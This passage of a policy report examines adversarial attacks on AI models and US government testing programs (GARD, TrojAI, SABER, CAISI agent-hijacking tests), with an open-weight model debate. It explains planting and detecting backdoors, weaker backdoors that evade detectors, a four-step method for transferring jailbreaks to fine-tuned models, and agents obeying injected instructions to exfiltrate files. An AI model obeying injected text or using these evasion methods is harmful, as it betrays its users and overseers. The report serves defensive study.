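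A defense can also work on one model and fail on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models and includes a defense based on paraphrasing. This defense cut the success rate of attacks from 45 to 5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate rose from 50 to 60 percent. The paper describes these figures as provisional because a simple rule-based program judged which attacks had succeeded. Even so, an agency that changes its model shouldn't assume that earlier tests of its defense still apply.

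### What a certified defense guarantees

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and gives the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. No change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

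R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The reason is that a small change to the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. After a change of size r, the share of copies with the original answer is at worst Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and this stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, R is 0.58. A change of 0.25 could lower the share from 99 to about 91 percent at worst, which leaves the answer the same.

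The formula doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. No change within the certified limit can alter a certified answer, even if the attacker has the weights, the source code and unlimited time. The share of test pictures with a correct, certified answer is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound. In practice, the system estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so there is a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong.

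The guarantee covers only very small changes, though. In the earlier example, an attacker shifted each of a picture's 150,000 values by 0.01, which nobody would notice. That change measures 3.9 on this scale, more than six times the certified 0.58. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs and lowers accuracy on unaltered ones.

A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack that makes changes too large for the certificate to cover but still invisible to a person. The classifier gives a wrong answer, and the system issues a "spoofed" certificate for it.

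Formal verification offers a similar guarantee by checking a network's calculations with methods used for avionics software. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it takes a lot of computation, handles only some mathematical operations, and doesn't yet scale to today's large models. Neither method would help much against the hostile port report, because the proofs cover only small changes to a harmless original and the attacker has added a whole paragraph.

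### NIST on the limits of robustness

Given the record of broken defenses, Vassilev and colleagues call designing mitigations "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process" and write that the field has a history of publishing defenses tested against weak attackers. They consider adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising defenses for classifiers, but all three require extra computation and trade accuracy for robustness. An organization may have to decide how many more mistakes on ordinary inputs it will accept in exchange for fewer under attack.

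Adding a detector doesn't avoid the difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also cite a result showing that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompts will trigger it. Training that makes the assistant less likely to obey a hostile document, without removing the possibility, therefore leaves some wording that works. The result doesn't establish how hard that wording is to find.

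This is why Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before deployment. It can block many kinds of attack and make the rest too much trouble for some attackers. If testing and repairs raised the work needed to beat the port assistant from an hour to a month, a petty criminal would probably give up, but an intelligence service with its own copy of the model might not. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that organizations that trust models with high-stakes tasks consider measures beyond testing.

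## Government programs that test defenses against informed attackers

University and company researchers did most of the work on broken defenses, but governments have also paid for tests since 2019. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which works for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, have run multi-year programs. NIST's AI center and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, have run shorter studies of AI agents. These tests are more useful to the port agency the more closely their attacker resembles a thief with a copy of the agency's model.

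### GARD and the Armory platform

In February 2019, DARPA (2019) described a new program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), to defend models against inputs meant to fool them. Its example was a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defenses protected models only against specific attacks that the defenses' developers had chosen in advance. DARPA wanted defenses against broad categories of attack, and a theory of what makes a model easy or hard to fool. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called its part a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

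The attacker in GARD controls what the model sees but can't change the model. How much the attacker knows depends on which attack the tester picks. Testers use the Armory platform, which takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. Some of these attacks need the model's weights to calculate gradients, while others need only its answers. The tester sets up a scenario, such as a camera looking for vehicles, adds a defense, runs the attacks and records how often the model is still right. The tester can then alter the scenario and repeat the test to see whether the defense holds up, which DARPA (2021) gave as one of Armory's purposes. If a defense does well against attacks that use only answers but badly against those that use gradients, it probably depends on the weights staying secret.

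The library contains only existing attacks, but an adaptive attacker invents a new one for the defense he faces. GARD's researchers addressed this partly through training. According to DARPA's *GARD* web page, Google Research supplied "test dummies", each representing a common idea for a defense, for other researchers to practice on. Another product, APRICOT, is a set of photographs for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in real surroundings.

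DARPA made all of these tools public. Bruce Draper, who managed the program, pointed out that cryptographers had improved their technology by "letting people take a run at things", as MeriTalk reported.

DARPA's page lists GARD's tools but gives no success rates for its defenses. The clearest sign of official use came in March 2024, when DARPA transferred capabilities from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). That office could use the tools on military systems. The owner of a system still has to decide which attacker to test against, so a test platform doesn't replace guidance.

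### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program dealt with a different attacker, one who tampers with a model before the victim receives it. This attacker plants a backdoor, or trojan, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. IARPA announced the program in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The last test rounds took place in late 2024, and the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

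In TrojAI, the defender has the model's weights, but usually not its training data, and has to find out what an attacker did to the weights. An agency that buys or downloads a finished model is in the same position. The attacker's main advantage is that he knows the trigger. Planting a backdoor can take very little data. Reese and colleagues describe a method that edits a language model's weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and 15 altered ones, and often produces a backdoor that works nearly every time.

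NIST ran the tests. It trained many models, some clean and some with backdoors, gave some of them to the competing research teams and kept the rest on its own servers. Each team submitted a program that estimated the probability that a model contained a backdoor. NIST ran the programs on machines with no network connection so the teams couldn't look at the hidden models. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, language models. Early rounds gave the teams many sample models to learn from, but some later ones gave them only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

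NIST first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of containing a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). A probability of 0.6 therefore gets a penalty of 0.92 and a probability of 0.9999 gets 9.2, although both are false alarms. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid extreme values. NIST then made ROC-AUC the main score. This is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

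Even if a detector scores perfectly on this scale, an agency checking a single model must still decide what probability is high enough to flag it. This is harder because backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a download site has a backdoor, about 50 of every 51 alarms will be false.

#### Two ways to search the weights

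The teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, a program computes statistics from the weights, such as their averages and extremes in each layer, and learns from sample models which patterns suggest tampering. It does not need to run the model. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so some teams sorted the weights first to make models comparable. The method is fast but works best on small models, because the changes that create a backdoor in a very large model are too slight to stand out.

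The other approach, trigger inversion, works backward from the model's behavior to the trigger. For an image classifier, the defender picks a category t and looks for the smallest change δ that makes many different pictures xᵢ come out as t:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖

The first term is the average loss for category t over n pictures, and the second, weighted by an adjustable factor λ, keeps the change small. The defender repeats the search for every category. If a tiny change makes the model label almost any picture "truck", and every other category requires a much larger change, somebody may have planted a trigger for "truck".

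Trigger inversion is nearly the same calculation that an attacker with the weights uses to fool a classifier, except that the change has to work on many pictures. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as models grew, but it also needs much more computation. With a language model, the defender has no short list of possible outputs to try, and a trigger could be any phrase or even a topic of conversation.

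#### What the detectors found and missed

In the language model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on NIST's hidden models. All the backdoors in that round worked at least 95 percent of the time. Testers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round the median drop in score on weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. But an attacker who can try his trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95 percent of the time, so he could use a weaker backdoor to avoid detection.

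Another experiment looked for signs of a backdoor inside language models while they ran. The testers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give its planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. In nearly every case the signal was present after the fourth of 32 layers. Probes like these could help engineers monitor a model for a backdoor they already know about. But the testers needed the trigger to train them, and an agency checking a new model doesn't have it.

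Removing backdoors proved harder than finding them. NIST scored the attempts by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the backdoor's success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. A repair that cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 to 40 percent and kept 90 percent of the model's score on ordinary tasks would score 0.54. Reese and colleagues show a results table for a language model round that opened in October 2024. The best entry scored 0.52, and an entry under the name of NIST's own sample program scored 0.45. Two other entries damaged the models so severely that they scored 25 and 23 percent on a four-option knowledge test, about what guessing would give.

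Reese, who managed the program when it ended, was more optimistic about distillation. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that training a smaller model from the suspect one was "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. He also hoped the program would lead to a commercial antivirus product for AI models. In the final report, he and his colleagues write that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

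#### Backdoors that nobody planted

The detectors also flagged clean models. Some of these had learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign that a picture contains a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and say that attackers could exploit them much as they would a planted trigger.

This finding matters to an agency whose model has leaked, because anyone with the weights can run trigger inversion. A thief could use it to search a stolen copy of a clean model for natural triggers. The agency can run the same search first and retrain the model or restrict its inputs if it finds one, but the thief may still find a trigger that the agency missed.

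In the final report, Reese and colleagues advise organizations to have a dedicated red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend filters, continuous monitoring and checks on where a model came from. Organizations don't have to follow these recommendations. The program didn't cover the largest models (those with more than about seven billion weights) or agents built on language models. Many detectors also depended on details of how NIST had trained the test models, so their scores are limited evidence of how they would perform on models from elsewhere.

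### SABER and attacks on military vehicles

GARD and TrojAI took place in laboratories. In March 2025, DARPA solicited proposals for a program to attack working military systems. The solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), criticizes much of the earlier research for assuming full access to the weights and perfect control over the model's input without asking how an enemy would get either. DARPA quotes the program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that nobody has a well-developed way to assess the AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use.

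SABER's red team consists of contractors and government specialists. The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at tasks such as reconnaissance. The team can put printed patches in the landscape, interfere with sensors or break into the computers that train the model. Each attack has to work through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly doesn't count.

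DARPA published two accounts of what the attackers may know. The solicitation rules out giving them passwords or model weights before an attack. A few weeks later, DARPA said in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently meaning almost none, and would vary how much information the attackers got in order to study the effect. The later document is probably the better guide to DARPA's plans.

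If DARPA compares access levels on the same vehicle, it will measure how much an attacker gains from having the weights, which the port agency would like to know. DARPA also allows the red team to steal weights by hacking a system and use them to improve a later attack. None of the other tests described here includes the theft. In SABER, a team could fail to steal the model or take so long that the copy was of little use.

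DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

ARTE = 1/(aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, T is the time to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the attack's cost. DARPA scales T and C to between 0 and 1 and chooses the factors a, b and c to suit the exercise. It expects the score to rise 40 percent above the starting level by the ninth month.

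The score can rise without the vehicle being in more danger. Suppose the three factors are weighted equally, and the first attacks leave the vehicle at 80 percent of its normal speed (P = 0.8), with time and cost both at 0.5. The score is 1.67. If the team then halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, the score is 2.31, which is 38 percent higher and almost meets the target. To judge the danger to the vehicle, its owner would need to see P on its own for each level of access.

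DARPA's solicitation doesn't include a total budget, but several awards are public. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, lists $3,888,370 for BAE Systems. BidPulsar, which tracks government contracts, lists $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. BAE's contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). If DARPA has kept to its planned schedule since February, the first exercise began around June 2026 and will end in early 2027.

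SABER won't produce defenses, although DARPA says the red team will tell the vehicles' operators what it learned. The agency hopes to leave behind a toolkit and a process that the Pentagon can reuse. Much of the work is classified up to the secret level, and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish. That secrecy is reasonable because the results could show how to stop American vehicles, but a port authority or a power company may never see them. SABER also excludes language models, so the port agency would learn little about hostile reports even from a full account.

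### Agent-hijacking tests

The closest match to the port example is a set of experiments by CAISI, NIST's AI center. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published on 17 January 2025, describes tests on an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. "Hijacking" here means indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

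The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent comes across a document or message containing hostile instructions while working on a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them. CAISI's staff corrected errors in the suite and added more dangerous goals for the attacker, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted address or send all of a user's files to a stranger. They report that the agent often complied.

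The strongest attack that came with the suite succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for the new model. They developed these on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, where the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment they are attacking. Whoever wrote the port report would be one such attacker, since they can't see the agency's system prompt.

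CAISI doesn't say what access the testers had. Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights, so they presumably sent prompts and read answers, as a customer would. If so, the rise from 11 to 81 percent came from knowing which model to attack and being able to practice on it. An attacker could get both by opening an account with the vendor. Having the weights might raise the success rate further, but these tests can't show by how much.

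#### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the testers also tried each attack 25 times. The attacks had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, 57 percent of attacks succeeded on a single attempt, and 80 percent succeeded at least once in 25 attempts.

If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been close to 100 percent. Some attacks probably worked on most attempts, while others had little or no chance no matter how many times the testers repeated them.

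An attacker can sometimes get many attempts from one document. If 25 analysts each ask the port assistant to summarize the same hostile report, the attacker gets 25 attempts. The agency could reduce the number by sharing one summary, but then everyone would depend on that single run.

CAISI also advises testers to report each goal separately, because an average hides how much damage each attack would do if it succeeded. Persuading the agent to steal many files worked less often than most of the other attacks but would do far more harm. Getting it to run a malicious script was both likely to work and dangerous. The port agency would want the figure for copying the inspection schedule, since an average that included harmless emails could greatly understate or overstate how well the assistant protects that file.

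#### A public competition

About a year later, the center published results from a much larger test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest held by Gray Swan, an AI security company. CAISI, the UK institute and several AI developers helped analyze the data. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and they found at least one successful attack against each model.

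The models faced an average of about 19,000 attempts each, so one success against each doesn't mean that they were equally weak. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always safer, so an agency choosing a model can't rely on general ability as a sign of security. CAISI doesn't describe the participants' access in detail, but nothing in its account suggests that they had the models' weights.

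After the contest, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true, so an attacker who can practice only on a weak model will often fail against a strong one. If somebody stole the weights of an unusually robust model, the attacks he developed on it might also work against weaker models from other companies, whose customers would have no reason to think the theft concerned them.

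NIST's center has also tested agents that use DeepSeek's open-weight models, which it found easier to hijack than leading American ones. The center's improved version of AgentDojo is free for anyone to use. Official guidance has moved more slowly than the testing. In January 2026, a year after the first hijacking tests, the center asked the public for information about securing agents, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) says that the responses may inform technical guidelines.

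### The programs side by side

| Program or test | What the attacker knows | Who has the weights | Attack or detection | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD, from 2019 | Depends on the attack, up to everything about the model | The tester, for gradient attacks | Attacks on defenses | Laboratory |
| TrojAI, 2020 to 2024 | The trigger he planted | The defender | Detection and removal | Laboratory |
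| SABER, from 2025 | Ranges from full knowledge to almost none | The red team in some experiments, or if it steals them | Attack | Vehicles and drones in field exercises |
| CAISI and UK institute, January 2025 | Which model the agent uses, and its answers | Apparently only the developer | Attack | Simulated offices and services |
| Gray Swan competition | Presumably the models' answers | Apparently not the participants | Attack | Simulated agent tasks |

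### Applying the results to deployed systems

In the SABER solicitation, DARPA calls earlier laboratory results "a large upper bound" on how effective attacks would be in practice. In the laboratory, a researcher can feed an altered image directly into a classifier. An enemy in the field has to print a patch that the camera must see from the right angle, in good light and without glare, and may also have to fool a second sensor that works differently. DARPA's web page for SABER says that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because of a lack of tests under such conditions.

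This objection has less force for text. A hostile paragraph usually reaches a language model word for word, so an attack that worked on a private copy doesn't weaken on the way, as a printed patch might. The differences between test and deployment come from the rest of the application. CAISI's simulated workspace had neither the port agency's filter nor an analyst who reads each draft before sending it, and either might stop an attack that succeeded in the test. A real system can also be weaker than the simulation if its operator has given the agent more access than it needs.

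The figures also go out of date. The 81 percent figure measures how a model from October 2024 fared against attacks written for it. Newer models may resist those attacks but fail against new ones, as the upgraded Sonnet did when it replaced the earlier version.

None of the results shows how much worse the agency's own position would be if the weights leaked, but the agency could find out if it runs the model on its own servers. It could hire two red teams of similar skill, give one a login to the assistant and the other a copy of the weights, and allow both the same number of attack attempts on the live system. If the second team did much better, the agency would know that its defenses depended on keeping the weights secret.

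## Open-weight models in government and defense systems

If the port agency had built its assistant on an open-weight model, whoever wrote the hostile report could download the weights from the developer instead of stealing them, and start practicing on them the same day. The agency's controls on its own storage would not prevent this.

Copies of a published model spread quickly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out, and the download site Hugging Face offers thousands of versions whose makers have removed every safeguard. But to attack the port assistant, the report's author would practice on the original model, with its refusals intact, because that is the model the agency runs.

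### What stays secret

An open-weight model's published files, like stolen weights, do not include the agency's system prompt, documents, tool permissions or any filters it wrote itself.

If the agency fine-tunes the model, the changes to the weights are secret too. A common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the published weights alone and adds a small correction to some of them. For one layer, with its weights arranged in a table W, the deployed version is

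W′ = W + BA

Everyone has the published weight matrix W, but only the agency has B and A, the matrices whose product is added to W to give the deployed matrix W′. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they hold 131,072 in total, less than 1 percent as many. A small correction can still change a model's answers a good deal, so its size alone doesn't show whether an attack prepared on W would work on W′.

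The agency might also try to hide which published model it started from. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* describes a study of Nemotron, a family of open models from the chip company NVIDIA. Some Nemotron releases descend from Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own base models. The researchers used one method to compare weights and another to compare behavior. Cisco reports that signs of the original model were still detectable after further training and release under another company's name. An outsider who can query an assistant could try the behavioral method.

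### Attacks that carry over to fine-tuned models

*One Leak Away* tests how much protection the secret changes give. The researchers took eight published chat models with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights each, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. They fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics, producing 40 targets. The attacker had the original model's weights and knew that the target descended from it, but couldn't query the target. Whoever wrote the port report would be in the same position.

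The attacks were jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted only if it worked on both the original and the fine-tuned model. With a standard gradient method called GCG, the average success rate ranged from 9.4 percent on the descendants of one Llama 2 model to 39.6 percent on those of Baichuan 2. The researchers' own method raised the range to between 62.6 and 89.0 percent. It works like this:

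1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the published model himself, on data unrelated to the target's.
2. He writes jailbreaks for the original and records which ones also work on his copies.
3. He trains a linear probe to predict, from the numbers inside the original model, whether a jailbreak will carry over. For descendants of one Llama 2 model, probes on the deeper layers were right about 75 percent of the time or more.
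4. He edits each jailbreak repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best on two counts: breaking the original and carrying over.

The attacker needs the published weights to do all of this, but he doesn't need access to the fine-tuned target. GCG, which was given the fine-tuned targets' weights, succeeded between 29.6 and 70.2 percent of the time, less often than the attack built from the published weights on all eight model families. AutoDAN, with the same full access as GCG, did better than that attack on four families and worse on the other four. The choice of method therefore mattered at least as much as access to the secret weights.

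The developer's fine-tuning method made little difference to the attack's success rate. Models adapted with LoRA were as easy to attack as the others or slightly easier, and further training on human preferences lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Starting from the wrong published model usually lowered it more, but many mismatched pairs still gave success rates above 60 percent, so hiding the name of the base model wouldn't be enough protection.

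An existing filter that looks for unnatural text stopped none of the attacks because they read like ordinary language. Two existing defenses that add safety instructions to the prompt lowered the attacks' success rate by at most 5 percentage points, which suggests that a secret system prompt is a weak obstacle.

The researchers report that their own defense cut the success rate to between 18 and 31 percent on the four families they tested. Before fine-tuning, the agency secretly reorders the model's units and rescales some of its weights in ways that cancel out, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before. It is hard to see why this works so well. Reordering alone shouldn't matter, since ordinary training would produce the same model with its units in a different order. Rescaling can change the course of training, and perhaps the fine-tuned model ends up further from the original.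 An agency should want to see someone repeat the result before relying on it.

The percentages don't transfer directly to the port assistant. The models were small and, by late 2026, old. The attacks were jailbreaks, in which the model receives the attacker's whole request as the user's prompt, whereas the hostile paragraph has to compete with an analyst's request and a long report. An agency that trained its model much more heavily on its own material might also move it further from the original than these datasets did.

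Agencies that use closed models face a milder version of the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues note that open-weight models make transfer attacks on closed systems feasible. But *One Leak Away* found that GCG attacks transferred much better from a target's ancestor than from an unrelated model, and attackers usually can't access a closed model's ancestor.

### Announcements, pilots and daily use

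The clearest case of daily military use involves closed models. OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, within five months. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The companies that make these products sell access to their leading models but keep the weights private.

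The Pentagon's plans for classified networks include open-weight models. In 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on those networks. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that NVIDIA's agreement centers on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models. Another of the eight, Reflection AI, works on open models but hadn't yet released one. An agreement allows a model on the network but isn't evidence that anyone is using it.

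In June 2026 the software company Palantir announced a Nemotron-based product for US agencies that want to run open models in environments they control (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed that customers were already using the models. If the seller's claim is right, some of this use is operational.

Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), a company post from December, describes the closest thing to a pilot. Scale AI customizes open models for businesses and agencies, and says it is working with a military customer to speed up intelligence work by training a model further. The finished model would be a fine-tuned model of the kind that *One Leak Away* studied, and readers of the post can guess at its base model.

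Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national security agencies in November 2024, and the same month Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 it had fine-tuned for military planning and intelligence analysis. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the government, added Llama to the AI tools it offers federal agencies. OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the start-up EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned the smaller one on military documents to run on devices with no network connection. These steps made the models available for government work but don't show that any agency depends on them.

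More of what military models learn may become secret. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of companies' models on classified material in accredited data centers. Models could already process such material but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. If it trained an open-weight model this way, an attacker could still download the original model but would not know what the trained copy had learned, such as how analysts describe a particular weapon.

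### Official tests of open-weight models

CAISI, NIST's AI center, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. According to TechRepublic, CAISI's work on DeepSeek stems from America's AI Action Plan, the White House's 2025 policy document, which calls for federal testing of advanced Chinese AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports on a comparison of DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. An agency can't determine from this ratio how often an attack would succeed, because success rates of 12 and 1 percent give the same ratio as rates of 60 and 5 percent.

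CAISI also found political censorship in DeepSeek's answers. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the censorship appeared to be part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's servers, because CAISI ran the weights locally. An agency that runs a published model on its own machines therefore still gets whatever the developer trained into the weights, even though it avoids the filters on the developer's servers.

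CAISI's most detailed results on hijacking an open-weight model are in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers, as an agency would. They gave it a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted hostile instructions in all three. For each combination of location and attacker goal, of which there were four, they used separate trial scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks. None of the attacks hijacked the model.

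The public attacks are a fixed list, so CAISI also ran an automated program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The result is still a large change from the DeepSeek results a year earlier, and suggests that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model easy to hijack.

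CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters on and the open-weight models with none, because a self-hosted model comes without them. The filters may therefore account for part of the gap, and an agency could narrow it by adding its own. The search program evidently doesn't need a model's weights, since it also attacked closed models that CAISI could reach only through cloud services. An attacker who used GLM-5.2's weights to compute attacks, or ran far more attempts on his own copy, might do better than CAISI's program did.

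CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards against misuse, but the port attacker can do so only on his own copy.

### Why agencies want open weights anyway

The most common argument for open-weight models is that anyone can inspect them. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* says that independent experts can evaluate an open model's risks and vulnerabilities. An agency benefits when a university finds and publishes a weakness, and the agency's own testers can do everything the attacker can. With a closed model, an attacker who steals the weights may know the model better than the agency that bought it.

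Inspection has limits, though. TrojAI's researchers had the weights of every model they examined and still missed some backdoors. Most developers of open-weight models also don't release their training data, so outsiders can study the finished model but can't check how it was trained.

Isolation is easier to verify with an open-weight model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that such a model can run entirely inside an organization's own environment, without sending prompts or data to an outside provider. The law firm warns that the organization may lose the provider's technical protections and contractual promises to cover certain losses. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*, a software vendor's blog post, describes a security team with about 17,000 attack events to analyze. Other models refused to process the attackers' code, so the team ran GLM-5.2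 locally, and no stolen credentials had to leave its network.

Isolating the network wouldn't stop the port attack, because the analysts themselves bring the hostile report onto it. But isolation would limit what a successful injection could do, since an assistant with no outside connection can't email the inspection schedule to a stranger.

The third attraction is control, and a dispute in 2026 showed its practical importance. Claude had been among the few models available on classified networks. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials expected to have moved every classified workload to other models by October. OpenAI's classified agreement keeps its models in the cloud, under safeguards that the company runs and updates. Outlook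 Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the agreement excludes edge devices, meaning hardware in the field. An agency that has a copy of an open-weight model can run it on such devices and keep using it after a dispute with the developer.

An agency that controls its model's updates can test one version thoroughly and keep using it without a vendor unexpectedly changing the model's behavior. But it also loses the chance that a vendor's unannounced update will break an attack someone spent weeks preparing.

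All of these advantages remain even if the adversary can get the model. They may well outweigh the exposure for an isolated system that has few permissions and reads little outside text. The port assistant is a harder case because it reads strangers' documents all day.

### US policy on open models

US policy favors open models. The AI Action Plan encourages American companies to publish them, partly so that other countries don't depend on Chinese ones. According to ComplexDiscovery, 25 companies and organizations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published a letter on 24 July 2026 asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, links the letter's timing to Moonshot AI's latest Kimi model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that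 Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

The argument is about whether companies should be free to publish weights. Neither side needs to settle the separate question of whether an agency that runs published weights should design its system differently. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) comes closer to that question. It warns that cloud companies now have to protect public AI tools against increasingly sophisticated attacks from China, Russia and North Korea.

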